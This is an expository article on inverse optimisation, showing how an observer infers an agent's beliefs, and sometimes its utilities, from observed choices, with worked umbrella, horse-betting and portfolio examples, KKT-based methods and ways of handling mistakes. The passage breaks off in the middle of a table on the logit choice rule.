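# Inverse optimisation: inferring an agent's beliefs from its behaviour

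## From an agent's choice back to its belief

Inverse optimisation starts with what somebody did and works out which goals, constraints or beliefs would have made it the best thing to do. It reverses ordinary optimisation, which starts with a goal and some constraints and works out the best thing to do. The survey *Inverse Optimization* (Chan, Mahmood and Zhu, 2021) lists uses in transport, health care and power systems, where researchers estimate people's preferences from their routes, treatments or electricity use.

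The same reasoning applies to beliefs. Some theorists start from what people say they believe, but economists mostly prefer to look at choices. Baccelli (2015) explains in *Do bets reveal beliefs?* that this is because a belief inferred from choices is one the person is ready to act on. Choices are also useful when people won't say what they believe. For example, competitors may see an investor's trades even if the investor doesn't want to explain the idea behind them.

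### The umbrella

Someone going for a long walk must decide whether to take an umbrella. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* uses the same case to introduce expected utility. The walker is the agent, the one who makes the choice. A neighbour at the window is the observer, who wants to know what the agent thinks about the weather.

The state is the fact that matters and that the agent is unsure of, here whether it will rain. The agent's belief is the probability it gives to each state, so a single number *p*, the probability of rain, describes all of it. Utility is a number for how good an outcome is by the agent's own standards. Suppose carrying the umbrella costs the agent 1, getting wet costs it 4, and the umbrella keeps it perfectly dry:

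| | Rain | No rain |
|---|---|---|
| Take the umbrella | −1 | −1 |
| Leave it at home | −4 | 0 |

The expected utility of an action is its average utility, weighted by the agent's belief. Taking the umbrella has an expected utility of −1 whatever the weather. Leaving it has an expected utility of −4*p*. An agent that picks the better of the two therefore takes the umbrella when 4*p* is at least 1, or when it thinks rain is at least 25% likely.

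The forward problem is to work out the action from the belief. An agent with *p* = 40% expects to lose 1.6 by leaving the umbrella and 1 by taking it, so it takes the umbrella. The neighbour, who sees the umbrella but not *p*, has the inverse problem of working out the belief from the action. The neighbour can conclude only that *p* lies somewhere between 25% and 100%, because an agent with any belief in that range would make the same choice.

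The neighbour would have learned more from seeing an agent without an umbrella, because that agent must put the chance of rain at 25% or less, a much narrower range. The threshold is the inconvenience of carrying the umbrella divided by the inconvenience of getting wet. If carrying it were no inconvenience, taking it would be a best choice under every belief, and the neighbour would learn nothing from seeing it.

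Now suppose the agent owns no umbrella and passes a stall that hires them out at a price *h*, which includes any inconvenience to the agent. The agent hires one if 4*p* is at least *h*. If it hires at 2, it puts the probability of rain at 50% or more. If it would refuse at 3, it puts the probability at 75% or less. Together, these responses place *p* between 50% and 75%, and testing prices between 2 and 3 would narrow the range further.

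The range from 50% to 75% is the consistent set, meaning all the beliefs under which the agent's behaviour would have been optimal. Mattila, Lourenço and colleagues (2019) use "consistent" in this sense in *Estimating Private Beliefs of Bayesian Agents Based on Observed Decisions*. Chan and colleagues describe a more general "inverse-feasible set", which can hold goals or constraints as well as beliefs. A belief is identified when the data and the assumptions fix it uniquely, and partially identified when they only narrow it down to a set. Identifying the belief in the umbrella case would take something like the exact price at which the agent is indifferent between hiring and not hiring. If that price is 2.6, *p* is 65%. For more than two states, Mattila and colleagues show that the belief is unique exactly when the lowest and highest probabilities in the consistent set are equal for every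 state.

Every value in the range explains the agent's choices equally well, 51% as well as 62%, so the calculation gives no reason to treat the middle as the best guess. An observer who wants one number needs other information, such as an earlier estimate of what the agent believes.

### What the observer has to assume

The neighbour got from an umbrella to a probability with the help of several things that were never visible from the window.

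The observer needs to know what the agent could have done instead. Refusing to hire at 3 sets an upper bound on *p* only if the alternative is to walk unprotected, because an agent with a raincoat in its bag may refuse even when it is quite certain of rain.

The observer also needs to know the agent's utilities. If this agent is wearing suede shoes and would lose 10 units of utility by getting wet, then carrying an umbrella, which loses it 1 unit, shows only that it puts the probability of rain at 10% or more. Sometimes the utilities are easy to obtain. Mattila and colleagues mention games with public rules, and preferences that the observer has already reconstructed from other choices. They group costs, constraints and actions as "public data", in contrast to the private belief. Often the observer has to guess the utilities, but it must restrict them somehow to infer anything about beliefs.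 *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) points out that one can always assign a utility of 1 to whatever the agent did and 0 to everything else, which makes any behaviour optimal without the agent needing any beliefs about the world.

The inference also assumes that the agent optimises. Many people carry an umbrella from October to April out of habit, so their doing so is no evidence about today's forecast. Detecting a failure to optimise takes at least two choices, because taking the umbrella and leaving it each fit some belief. An agent that hires at 3 and refuses at 2 would have to put the chance of rain at 75% or more and also at 50% or less, so its consistent set is empty and at least one assumption is false. The empty set does not show which one. The agent may have blundered, or it may have looked at the sky between the two offers and changed its mind. The hire example implicitly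 assumed that the belief stayed the same from one price to the next. It also assumed that the agent learned nothing from the price itself, which is doubtful if stallholders charge more when they see clouds coming.

### Three versions of the inverse problem

In the umbrella example the observer knew the utilities and solved for the belief, but an observer who knows the belief can instead find a range for the utility. Suppose the observer knows that the agent accepts a forecast of a 30% chance of rain, but doesn't know how much the agent minds getting wet. Call that loss *w*. If the agent hires the umbrella at a price of 2, then 0.3*w* is at least 2. If the agent refuses it at 3, then 0.3*w* is at most 3, so *w* lies between about 6.7 and 10.

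Most of the applied work has been of this kind. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, survey two fields that infer preferences from choices people make over time, one in econometrics and one in machine learning. The machine-learning field, inverse reinforcement learning, goes back to a paper by Ng and Russell in 2000. Its practical motive was that engineers often cannot write down the goal of a task, such as scrambling an egg, but can demonstrate the task and have a machine infer the goal. The largest published application that Rawat and Rust know of used 110 million Google Maps trips to estimate how travellers trade off time, distance, hills, safety and scenery. Recommendations based on the result improved a measure of route quality by 16 to 24%. The observer still has to assume what travellers expected each road to be like, because a driver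 who avoids a fast road may dislike fast roads or may wrongly expect a traffic jam.

That driver is an example of the hardest version, where the observer knows neither the belief nor the utility and wants to infer both. In the umbrella example, the observer can infer from the two hire decisions only that *p* times *w* lies between 2 and 3. An agent with *p* = 60% and *w* = 4 and an agent with *p* = 30% and *w* = 8 both have a product of 2.4, so they will make the same choice at every price, and observing more prices will not distinguish them. *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (2026) describes the same problem in a richer statistical model, in which choices under uncertainty provide little information for separating beliefs from utilities.

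The observer can still ask whether any belief and utility together would explain the choices. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) uses a test by Echenique and Saito (2015), which applies to a finite list of choices an agent made at known prices, where the payoffs are in money and depend on the state. The agent passes exactly when a single belief that gives every state a positive probability, combined with a single risk-averse utility function, would make all its choices optimal. Passing does not show that only one such pair exists.

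### Where the idea came from

The belief version is the oldest, and it began with gambling. Frank Ramsey in Cambridge and Bruno de Finetti in Italy, working independently in the late 1920s, both proposed to measure how strongly a person believes something by the bets the person will accept. Hiring an umbrella is in fact a bet of this sort: the agent pays *h* now for something worth 4 to it if it rains. Baccelli calls betting a minimal form of action, since someone who bets is only trying to benefit from how the world goes, with no attempt to change it. (A footballer who bets on his own match is therefore a poor subject.)

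De Finetti's method recovers people's beliefs only if they are risk-neutral, meaning that twice the money is exactly twice as good for them, and most people are not. Suppose an agent has 100, its utility for money is the square root of the amount, and someone offers it a ticket that costs 50 and pays 100 if it rains. If it buys the ticket, it ends up with 150 if it rains and 50 if it doesn't. If it refuses, it keeps its 100. Buying gives it a higher expected utility only if it thinks the chance of rain is above about 57%. An agent that thinks the chance is 55% will therefore refuse, and an observer who assumes risk neutrality will wrongly conclude that it puts the chance at 50% or below.

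Leonard Savage removed this restriction in 1954. He started from an agent's preferences among all possible acts, where an act is anything that assigns an outcome to every state. He showed that if these preferences meet certain conditions, the agent behaves as an expected-utility maximiser with a unique probability for each event and a utility function that is unique except for the choice of zero and unit. Two difficulties keep this from fully solving the version with both unknown. First, one of the conditions requires that the agent's ranking of events by likelihood not depend on the size of the prize. If it would rather stake a prize of 100 on rain than on a coin landing heads, it must have the same preference for a prize of 9. Baccelli shows that this can fail for a sensible agent whose utility for money depends on which state occurs. Second, no observer sees an agent's preferences among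 all possible acts, which makes the finite test of Echenique and Saito useful.

In economics, Paul Samuelson introduced revealed preference in a 1938 article. According to Econlib's *Paul Anthony Samuelson*, he wanted to tell from a consumer's purchases alone whether a change in prices had left the consumer better off. A shopper who buys one basket of goods when another was affordable has shown a preference for the first. Afriat's theorem of 1967 turned this idea into a complete test. *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles*, a survey by Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah (2024), states that purchases fit some continuous and increasing utility function if and only if they contain no revealed preference cycle with a strict relation in it. A shopper creates a cycle by showing a preference for A over B, for B over C, and then for C over A.

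None of this requires anybody to have a utility function in their head. In his Nobel lecture, Samuelson compares the economist to a physicist who finds it useful to treat a ball rolling down a slope as if it were minimising some quantity. That description predicts the ball's path even though the ball has no aims.

Engineers came to the inverse problem from automatic control. A control law is a rule that turns the measured condition of a system into an action, as an autopilot does. In 1964 Rudolf Kalman asked which objectives would make a given control law optimal. He fully solved a simple case, linear systems with one control variable and costs that grow with the square of the error. Kalaba and Bellman had taken up an inverse problem of control a year earlier, in *An inverse problem in dynamic programming and automatic control* (1963).

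The name inverse optimisation comes from operations research, the mathematics of planning and logistics, where the study of earthquakes inspired the idea. Geophysicists cannot measure the inside of the Earth directly, so they infer it from what reaches the surface. Burton and Toint (1992) treated seismic waves as taking the quickest path through a network of underground cells and used the observed paths to work out how long each cell takes to cross. *Inverse Optimization* (Ahuja and Orlin, 2001) gave such problems a general form. The observer starts with a rough estimate of the costs, sees a solution that may not be optimal under them, and changes the costs as little as possible to make it optimal. If the neighbour had guessed *p* = 40% beforehand and then saw the agent hire at 2 and refuse at 3, the same principle would move the guess to 50%, the nearest belief that fits.

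Ahuja and Orlin also proved that the inverse problem is often no harder than the forward problem. When the forward problem is a linear programme, one that minimises a weighted sum subject to linear constraints, the inverse problem is a linear programme too, under the two measures of change they consider. In one of their examples, a planner who wants drivers to spread efficiently over a road network looks for the smallest tolls that make the desired routes the cheapest. The planner sets the tolls to produce a behaviour, while the neighbour at the window estimates something that already exists, but the mathematics is the same.

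The weights in these problems were usually prices, distances or travel times. In an expected utility, the weights are the agent's probabilities. Mattila and colleagues therefore keep the costs fixed, treat the belief as the unknown set of weights, and use inverse optimisation to find every belief that would have led to the observed decision.

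## Solving for every belief that makes one choice optimal

The umbrella case was simple because one number described the belief, and a choice showed only whether that number was above or below a threshold. With three or more states, a belief is a list of probabilities, and the observer must find which lists would have led to the choice. Suppose again that the observer knows the agent's utilities and options and sees one choice.

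### Choosing from a menu

An agent is at a race with three horses. It can bet on horse 1 (action *a*), bet on horse 2 (action *b*) or keep its money (action *c*). Nobody is taking bets on horse 3. In units of utility, the actions pay:

| | Horse 1 wins | Horse 2 wins | Horse 3 wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| *a* | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| *b* | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| *c* | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Write *p*₁, *p*₂ and *p*₃ for the probabilities the agent gives to each horse winning. Its expected utility is 6*p*₁ from *a*, 6*p*₂ from *b* and 2 from *c*. If it picks *a*, then *a* must do at least as well as each alternative:

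- against *b*, 6*p*₁ ≥ 6*p*₂, so *p*₁ ≥ *p*₂
- against *c*, 6*p*₁ ≥ 2, so *p*₁ ≥ 1/3

Probabilities also can't be negative and have to add up to 1. Nothing else follows from the bet.

These conditions give a range for each horse's probability of winning. *p*₁ lies between 1/3 and 1. *p*₂ is at most 1/2, because horse 2 can't be likelier to win than horse 1 and their probabilities can't sum to more than 1. *p*₃ is at most 2/3, because *p*₁ is at least 1/3. So the agent may bet on horse 1 while thinking that horse 3 is twice as likely to win. It would have preferred to bet on horse 3 at the same odds, but that bet wasn't available.

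Each condition is a linear inequality, meaning that it only multiplies the probabilities by known numbers and adds them up. All possible beliefs can be drawn as a triangle, with certainty about one horse at each corner. Each inequality cuts the triangle along a straight line and keeps one side. The consistent set for a bet on horse 1 is a four-sided region with corners at (1, 0, 0), (1/2, 1/2, 0), (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) and (1/3, 0, 2/3), which covers about 39% of the triangle. The region for a bet on horse 2 is its mirror image, and the region for keeping the money covers the remaining 22%.

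Any average of two beliefs in a piece is also in that piece, so the pieces have no holes or dents. *Residual Expertise Is Not Decision Value* (2026) gives the general result that, in any finite menu, the beliefs that make an action optimal form a convex polytope. This is a flat-sided shape without holes or dents, in as many dimensions as are needed to describe the belief.

The three ranges contain less information than the inequalities they came from. A belief of 40%, 50% and 10% falls inside every range, but it makes *b* worth 3 and *a* only 2.4, so an agent who held it would not have picked *a*. The observer should therefore keep the inequalities and use the ranges only as a summary.

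The set of beliefs that fit a choice depends heavily on the options the agent turned down. Suppose a bookmaker had also offered 6 on horse 3, and the agent had still bet on horse 1. Then *p*₁ ≥ *p*₃ too, and the upper limit on *p*₃ falls from 2/3 to 1/2. Suppose instead that the agent had faced all three bets and kept its money. Then it gives no horse a probability above 1/3, so it must give each exactly 1/3. One choice from a menu can therefore identify a belief, but only by a fluke, since this agent is indifferent between all four actions.

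Sometimes no belief makes a choice optimal. Suppose the original menu also included a ticket that pays 2.5 if either horse 1 or horse 2 wins. No expected-utility maximiser would buy this hedge. Whichever of the two horses the agent thinks likelier has at least half of their combined probability, so a bet that pays 6 on that horse is worth at least as much as a ticket that pays 3 if either wins, and more than one that pays 2.5. (An agent sure that horse 3 will win keeps its money.) Buying the ticket would therefore be enough to show that an assumption was wrong, whereas the umbrella example took two contradictory choices.

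*Structural Results for Partially Observed Markov Decision Processes* (2015) presents a theorem of Edward Sondik's about agents that plan ahead over a fixed number of steps, with finitely many actions and possible observations. Straight cuts still divide these agents' possible beliefs into finitely many convex polytopes, with a single best action in each. But two separate polytopes can have the same best action, so the consistent set can be in pieces, and the average of two consistent beliefs may not be consistent.

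### Choosing an amount

Comparing the action with every alternative works only if the observer can list the alternatives. Chan and colleagues note that this is why early work on inverse optimisation concentrated on problems such as choosing a route through a network. An investor deciding how much to put into a fund has infinitely many alternatives, so the observer needs a different method.

Suppose an agent puts a share *u* of its money into a stock fund and keeps the rest in cash, which earns nothing. The fund's expected return is +10% in a good market and −5% in a bad one. Let π be the probability the agent gives to a good market. The agent also dislikes risk, and this costs it 0.025*u*². It therefore maximises

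*u*(0.10π − 0.05(1 − π)) − 0.025*u*²,

which simplifies to *u*(0.15π − 0.05) − 0.025*u*².

If the agent increases *u* slightly, its utility changes at a rate of 0.15π − 0.05 − 0.05*u*. The agent should invest more when this rate is positive and less when it is negative, so the best share is where the rate is zero, at *u* = 3π − 1. An agent that cannot bet against the fund chooses *u* = 0 whenever this formula gives a negative share, and an agent that cannot borrow chooses *u* = 1 whenever it gives a share above 1.

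The Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions extend this reasoning to any number of quantities and constraints. They are usually stated for minimising a cost, which here is utility with the sign reversed. The gradient is the list of slopes of that cost, one for each quantity the agent controls. The lecture notes *Optimality conditions for constrained optimization* (Davenport and Romberg, 2026) derive the conditions from one geometric fact. If the cost is convex (bowl-shaped) and the set of permitted choices has no dents, a choice is best exactly when moving in any permitted direction would not lower the cost.

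With no constraints every direction is permitted, so every slope has to be zero.

Now suppose the quantities can't be negative. A quantity above zero can move both ways, so its slope must be zero. A quantity at zero can only go up, so its slope may be positive, because the agent would then want to lower the quantity but can't. We write λ for these slopes. Each λ is at least zero, and it is zero wherever the quantity is positive, a condition called complementary slackness.

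Suppose also that the quantities have to add up to a fixed total, as the shares of a portfolio do. The agent can then only move money from one asset to another. No such move helps if all the assets it holds have the same slope, and that common slope can be any number. The conditions write it as −ν. If there are several linear requirements, written together as *Au* = *b*, each has its own ν, and their combined effect on the slopes is *A*ᵀν. Putting the two kinds of constraint together gives

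gradient − λ + *A*ᵀν = 0.

The numbers λ and ν are Lagrange multipliers. *Lagrange Duality*, an appendix to an online textbook, explains that a positive λ means the agent would cross the constraint if it were allowed to.

Convexity matters because the KKT conditions only test small changes to the action. If the cost function isn't convex, an action at a local minimum can pass the test even when a very different action has a much lower cost. In a convex problem, every local minimum is also a global minimum, so the KKT conditions are both necessary and sufficient for optimality. Necessity ensures that the calculation doesn't rule out the agent's real belief, and sufficiency ensures that every belief it keeps would have made the action optimal.

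### Fixing the action and solving for the belief

Mattila and colleagues swap the known and the unknown in these conditions. In their Theorem 1, the observer fixes the action at the one the agent took, *u*\*, and solves for the belief.

Let there be *K* states, let *c*(*i*, *u*) be the cost of action *u* in state *i*, and let π₁ to π*ₖ* be the agent's probabilities. The expected cost is an average of the costs in the separate states, weighted by the belief, so its gradient is the same weighted average of their gradients. The theorem's conclusion is that the agent could have held the belief π if and only if some λ and ν satisfy the following:

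- π₁ + … + π*ₖ* = 1, and no probability is negative
- no λ is negative, and λ is zero for every quantity that is positive in *u*\*
- π₁∇*c*(1, *u*\*) + … + π*ₖ*∇*c*(*K*, *u*\*) − λ + *A*ᵀν = 0

Here ∇*c*(*i*, *u*\*) is the gradient of the cost in state *i* at the agent's action *u*\*. The proof uses the KKT conditions. If the cost is convex and differentiable in every state, its average over states is too, so with linear constraints the KKT conditions are necessary and sufficient for optimality. The requirement that *u*\* be permitted needs no separate condition, since the agent chose it.

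The swap makes the problem easier. When *u* is unknown, the gradients may depend on it in complicated ways, and complementary slackness multiplies one unknown by another. Once the observer has seen *u*\*, the gradients are known numbers, and complementary slackness only requires certain λs to be zero. The conditions are then linear in π, λ and ν, even if the agent's own problem was nonlinear. Ahuja and Orlin had used complementary slackness similarly to find the costs in linear programmes.

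In the investor's case, the slope of the cost with respect to the fund is 0.05*u* − 0.10 in a good market and 0.05*u* + 0.05 in a bad one. Weighted by the belief, this comes to 0.05*u* + 0.05 − 0.15π. Cash has a slope of zero in both. The two shares add up to 1 and neither can be negative, so there is one ν and a λ for each asset. The cash equation makes ν equal to the λ for cash, which leaves

0.05*u* + 0.05 − 0.15π = λ(fund) − λ(cash).

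An agent that puts half its money in the fund holds both assets, so both λs are zero and π = 0.5 exactly. An agent with nothing in the fund holds cash, so only λ(fund) can be positive. The left side then becomes 0.05 − 0.15π and must be at least zero, so π ≤ 1/3. An agent with everything in the fund has λ(fund) = 0, and the same steps give π ≥ 2/3.

| Share in the fund | What the observer learns |
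|---|---|
| 0 | π ≤ 1/3 |
| 0.2 | π = 0.4 |
| 0.5 | π = 0.5 |
| 0.8 | π = 0.6 |
| 1 | π ≥ 2/3 |

Inferring expectations from portfolios is an old idea in finance. Sharpe (1974), in *Imputing Expected Security Returns from Portfolio Composition*, observed that most investors either never spell out their predictions or keep them secret. More recently, Nicolai and Risteska inferred mutual fund managers' expected returns from their holdings to find out whether personal experience affects how they form expectations. Mattila and colleagues suggest that a sudden change in an investor's reconstructed belief could be a sign of insider trading.

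The observer can also solve the same conditions for a different unknown. *Inverse Portfolio Optimization with Synthetic Investor Data* (2025) takes the expected returns as given and looks for the level of risk aversion that best reproduces the portfolios.

### Bounds, predictions and a single best guess

With many states the observer can't draw the consistent set, but can still find the range of probabilities it allows for each state. Mattila and colleagues find the smallest and largest values of π₁ that satisfy all the conditions, then do the same for π₂ and so on. Each minimum or maximum is a linear programme, which standard software solves quickly, and *K* states need 2*K* of them. For the bet on horse 1, this method would give the same ranges as before: 1/3 to 1 for π₁, 0 to 1/2 for π₂ and 0 to 2/3 for π₃.

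These programmes also carry out the uniqueness test described earlier, in which the smallest and largest values must be equal for every state.

The same method can bound any weighted sum of the probabilities. This is useful because an observer may be able to predict an agent's choice without knowing its exact belief. Suppose the agent that bet on horse 1 must now choose between a sure 1.5 and a ticket that pays 5 if either horse 1 or horse 2 wins. The smallest value of *p*₁ + *p*₂ in its consistent set is 1/3, so the ticket is worth at least 1.67 to the agent. The observer can be confident that the agent will take the ticket, provided its belief hasn't changed. If the sure amount were 2, the observer couldn't tell which option the agent would choose.

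Sometimes the observer needs a single belief and has a guess to start from. In the portfolio case, Mattila and colleagues suggest using the observer's own view of the market, or the belief reconstructed in the previous period, as the guess. The observer then chooses the consistent belief nearest to the guess, as in the umbrella example, measured by the straight-line distance between the two lists of probabilities.

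Suppose the observer at the racecourse guessed that the agent gave the three horses a 20%, 30% and 50% chance of winning. An agent with that belief would have kept its money, but this one bet on horse 1. The nearest belief consistent with the bet is about 33%, 23% and 43%, found by raising horse 1 to the minimum of 1/3 and subtracting half the increase from each of the other two.

This estimate is arguably too cautious. When the guess is inconsistent, the nearest consistent belief is always on the edge of the set, where the agent is indifferent between its choice and an alternative. Here the alternative is keeping its money, and indifference is a strange thing to conclude about somebody who has just placed a bet. An observer who began by treating every belief in the triangle as equally likely, and then averaged the beliefs that fit, would arrive at 58%, 18% and 24%. Which method is better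 depends on how much the observer trusts the initial guess. Junca and Leiva (2025), in *Apprenticeship learning with prior beliefs using inverse optimization*, describe the general method as minimising, over all the answers that fit, a criterion that encodes the prior knowledge.

### What a binding constraint hides

An investor whose share is between 0 and 1 reveals its belief exactly, while one whose share is 0 or 1 reveals only a range of beliefs, because many different desired shares lead to that same choice.

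Three agents might put the probability of a good market at 30%, 10% and 0% respectively. If they could bet against the fund, their best shares would be −0.1, −0.7 and −1, and the observer could tell them apart. Because they can't bet against it, all three hold nothing. A binding constraint turns a range of unconstrained choices into one, and Mattila and colleagues give this as the reason an agent's belief can't be uniquely reconstructed.

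The multiplier contains the missing information. For an agent with nothing in the fund, λ(fund) is 0.05 − 0.15π, which is 0.005, 0.035 and 0.05 for these three, so an observer who knew λ could solve for π. In principle, the observer could learn λ from how much utility the agent would give up, per unit bet, for permission to bet a little against the fund. Such permission is not usually for sale, so the observer can usually conclude only that π ≤ 1/3.

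Real investors face such limits. Chinese mutual funds, for example, may not take short positions, the usual way to profit from a fall in price. VoxChina's *Visible Hands* cites theoretical work showing that such a ban keeps prices from fully reflecting negative information. It also limits what an observer can infer from a fund's holdings, because a manager who thinks a company will do slightly badly and one who expects it to collapse may both own none of its shares.

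### Why one equation cannot fix three probabilities

With two market states, the belief had one unknown, so the one equation from an investor between the limits was enough to find it. If we add a third state, a flat market in which the fund earns nothing, the belief has three probabilities that must add up to 1, which leaves two unknowns.

If the agent again puts half its money in the fund, the slope condition implies that it expects a return of 2.5%, since 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.025. Many beliefs give that average. One gives good and bad markets a 50% chance each. Another gives a good market a 25% chance and a flat market a 75% chance. Every mixture of these two beliefs also fits, so the set of consistent beliefs is a line segment. The probability of a bad market ranges from 0 to 50% along this segment, even though no constraint binds and the observer knows the agent's utility perfectly.

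A second fund can supply the missing equation. Suppose it earns nothing in a good market, +10% in a flat one and −5% in a bad one, and that the agent pays a separate risk penalty of the same form for it. The agent puts 50% in the first fund, 30% in the second and 20% in cash. The slopes of its cost in each state are then:

| | Good | Flat | Bad | Average must be |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First fund | −0.075 | 0.025 | 0.075 | 0 |
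| Second fund | 0.015 | −0.085 | 0.065 | 0 |
| Total probability | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

In the last row, the "average" is the sum of the probabilities. The only belief that satisfies all three rows is 40% good, 30% flat and 30% bad.

The second fund has to differ enough from the first. If it always earned half as much, the agent would hold half as much of it under any belief, and the second row would only repeat the first. *Inverse Filtering for Hidden Markov Models with Applications to Counter-Adversarial Autonomous Systems* (Mattila, Rojas and colleagues, 2020) gives the general rule for an agent whose choice is unconstrained. If a table like the one above has a column for each state, and no column is a weighted sum of the others, the belief is unique, and the paper gives a formula for it. So the rule can apply to *K* states only if the agent controls at least *K* − 1 separate quantities.

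The rule is sufficient for a unique belief but not necessary. Suppose the only fund earns +5%, 0 or −5%, and the agent puts everything into it. To want a share of 1 under the same risk penalty, the agent must expect a return of at least 5%, which requires certainty of a good market. The belief is therefore unique, even though there is only one equation for three states and the agent is at a limit. The smallest-and-largest test detects this because it uses the fact that probabilities can't be negative.

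Mattila and colleagues' 2019 paper illustrates the opposite case with a synthetic market of three states and three assets. In one example a constraint binds, and the consistent set is a line of beliefs that all lead to the same portfolio. When an investor holds all three assets, the observer has three slope equations, plus the requirement that the probabilities add up to 1. These four equations are normally enough to determine the three probabilities and ν. If the investor leaves one asset out, its λ becomes a fifth unknown, so the equations are satisfied by a line of beliefs instead of a single one.

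### When the observer has the costs slightly wrong

So far we have assumed that the observer knows the agent's costs exactly. In practice, an observer of investors would have to estimate expected returns and risks from public market data, and the estimates would contain errors.

Mattila and colleagues tested how much this matters, using an example from their synthetic market in which the consistent set was a single belief. They added random errors to the expected returns and to the covariances, which measure how risky the assets are and how far they move together. The errors had a standard deviation of 5% in one test and 10% in the other. Over 40 simulations, all the estimated beliefs were close to the true one, and they concluded that the method is robust to small errors.

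This evidence is encouraging but thin. It comes from one example, and the paper shows the closeness in a plot without giving a figure for it. The errors were also random and separate for each entry, so some may have cancelled out. An observer who misjudges how much the agent dislikes risk makes a single large error, which is unlikely to cancel out. In the two-state fund example, an observer who thought the risk penalty was 0.05*u*², twice its true size, would infer from a share of 0.5 that π is 67% when it is 50%.

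The effect of an error also depends on how much the fund's returns differ between states. Suppose the observer overstates both returns by 10%, taking them to be +11% and −5.5%. A share of 0.5 then gives π = 48%, close to the correct 50%. Now suppose the fund really earns +3% in a good market and +2% in a bad one. With the right figures, the observer would again infer 50% from a share of 0.5. But an observer who overstated these returns by the same 10% would infer 27%, because the error is large relative to the gap between the two returns. If the observer overstated them by 30%, both returns would be above the 2.5% that the agent's share implies, and no belief would be consistent with that share.

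## Combining many choices and allowing for mistakes

One choice is usually consistent with many possible beliefs. If the agent makes several choices while holding the same belief, that belief must be consistent with all of them, so the observer can rule out any belief that conflicts with even one choice.

The calculation hardly changes when there are several choices, since each one adds constraints on the same beliefs. Suppose the agent that bet on horse 1 also takes a sure 2 over a ticket that pays 5 if horse 3 wins. This adds the inequality 5*p*₃ ≤ 2 and lowers the upper limit on *p*₃ from 2/3 to 2/5. For an investor, each purchase has its own multipliers λ and ν, but all the purchases share one π. Purchases on different days can therefore constrain π as a second fund did in the three-state market, as long as the funds on offer differ enough from day to day.

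Fatemi, Maskan and colleagues (2026), in *Tight Generalization Bounds for Noiseless Inverse Optimization*, bound the observer's error after a given number of choices, for an agent that never makes a mistake and whose menus arrive at random. They infer the hidden weights in a weighted sum, and the result covers beliefs because a belief is a list of such weights. The observer picks one belief that fits all *T* choices so far, for example the one nearest to an initial guess. With probability at least 1 − δ, the chance that this belief rules out the agent's next choice is then at most 2(*d* + ln(1/δ))/*T*, where *d* is the number of weights. With three horses and 95% confidence, this bound is 12% after 100 choices and 1.2% after 1,000.

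Ties leave a loophole in this guarantee. Suppose the race may also be called off, in which case every action pays the same. An agent certain that the race will be called off would be indifferent between all its options, so this belief is consistent with any choice but can't be used to predict one. Fatemi and colleagues close the loophole by picking a belief well inside the consistent set, away from the ties, and they get the same *d*/*T* rate for predicting the exact action. The nearest-belief method instead picks a belief on the edge of the set whenever the guess doesn't fit.

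### What to do when nothing fits

Suppose an agent hires the umbrella at 1 and at 2 but refuses it at 3, which puts *p* between 50% and 75%. Distracted by a phone call, it then refuses an offer at 0.4. That refusal is optimal only if *p* is 10% or less, so no value of *p* fits all four choices. Longer records are more likely to contain such a mistake. An agent that slips once in every fifty choices has only a 13% chance of making a hundred choices without a slip.

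Chan and colleagues distinguish "classical" methods, which insist on a perfect fit, from "data-driven" ones, which penalise each misfit and look for the smallest total penalty. The answer then depends on how the observer measures misfit. Mohajerin Esfahani, Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues (2015), in *Data-driven Inverse Optimization with Imperfect Information*, compare the main candidates:

- *Distance from the predicted action* is the squared distance between what the agent did and the nearest action that would have been optimal under the candidate belief.
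- *Utility lost* is how much the agent's action gave up, judged by the candidate belief.
- *Violation of the optimality conditions* is how far the slopes are from satisfying the KKT conditions. One version, the first-order loss, is the largest gain that the slopes at the agent's action seem to promise from moving elsewhere.

The measures give different results for the investor who put half its money in the fund. Under a candidate belief of π = 47%, the optimal share is 0.4. The squared distance is 0.01, and the utility lost is 0.00025. The slope at the chosen share is 0.005, whereas it would be zero if that share were optimal. The first-order loss is 0.0025, ten times the utility actually lost, because the calculation extends the slope at 0.5 down to a share of 0, even though the slope changes sign at 0.4.

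If the cost is convex and differentiable, the distance, the utility lost and the first-order loss are all zero exactly when the action is optimal. The three measures therefore give the same answer on perfect data but weigh mistakes differently. For the agent with the phone, who has only two actions, the distance measure counts wrong predictions. That count is lowest, at one, for beliefs from 50% to 75%. The total utility lost is smallest for beliefs from 25% to 50%. At a belief of 60%, refusing the umbrella at a price of 0.4 loses 2 units of utility. At 40%, that refusal loses only 1.2, but hiring at a price of 2 becomes a mistake that loses 0.4, for a total of 1.6.

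Here the count does better, because the phone call had nothing to do with the stakes. But an agent with *p* = 50% that refuses at 1.95 has lost only 0.05, and the count gives this near-tie the same weight as the refusal at 0.4. Utility lost is the better measure when most of an agent's mistakes are close calls. However, it also comes out lower for beliefs under which little is at stake. Adding a 90% chance that the race is called off to any belief about the horses shrinks every loss to a tenth without changing the predictions.

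Minimising the distance is NP-hard even for linear objectives, meaning that no known method is fast on all large problems. Minimising the utility lost or the violation of the conditions is a convex problem when the unknowns enter the objective linearly, as a belief does. Mohajerin Esfahani and colleagues accept that distance best captures the aim of predicting what the agent will do, so the main argument for the other two measures is that they are easier to minimise.

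They also propose a tolerance for agents that choose an action slightly worse than the best one. If the phone owner will accept a loss of up to 0.2, hiring at 2 implies only that *p* is at least 45%, and refusing at 3 implies only that it is at most 80%. The tolerance needs a justification independent of the choices, though. Reconciling all four choices would require a tolerance of 0.8, and an observer who raises it until the data fit has assumed that a single belief explains the choices without testing whether it does.

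### When better actions are only more likely

A different approach is to build the mistakes into the model of the agent. Under the logit rule, also called Boltzmann rationality, the probability of an action is proportional to e raised to the power of its expected utility times a number called the precision. An agent with a precision of zero chooses at random, and as the precision rises it picks the best action more and more reliably. For an umbrella at price *h*, the rule becomes

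chance of taking it = 1 / (1 + e^(−precision × (4*p* − *h*))).

Imagine that the neighbour watches the agent over many days with the same forecast, and the agent carries the umbrella 73% of the time at price 1. This means that the precision times (4*p* − 1) equals 1, which many pairs satisfy:

| Precision | Belief | Takes it at price 1 | At price 2 | At price 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 75% | 73% | 62% | 50% |
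| 1 | 50% | 73% | 50% | 27% |
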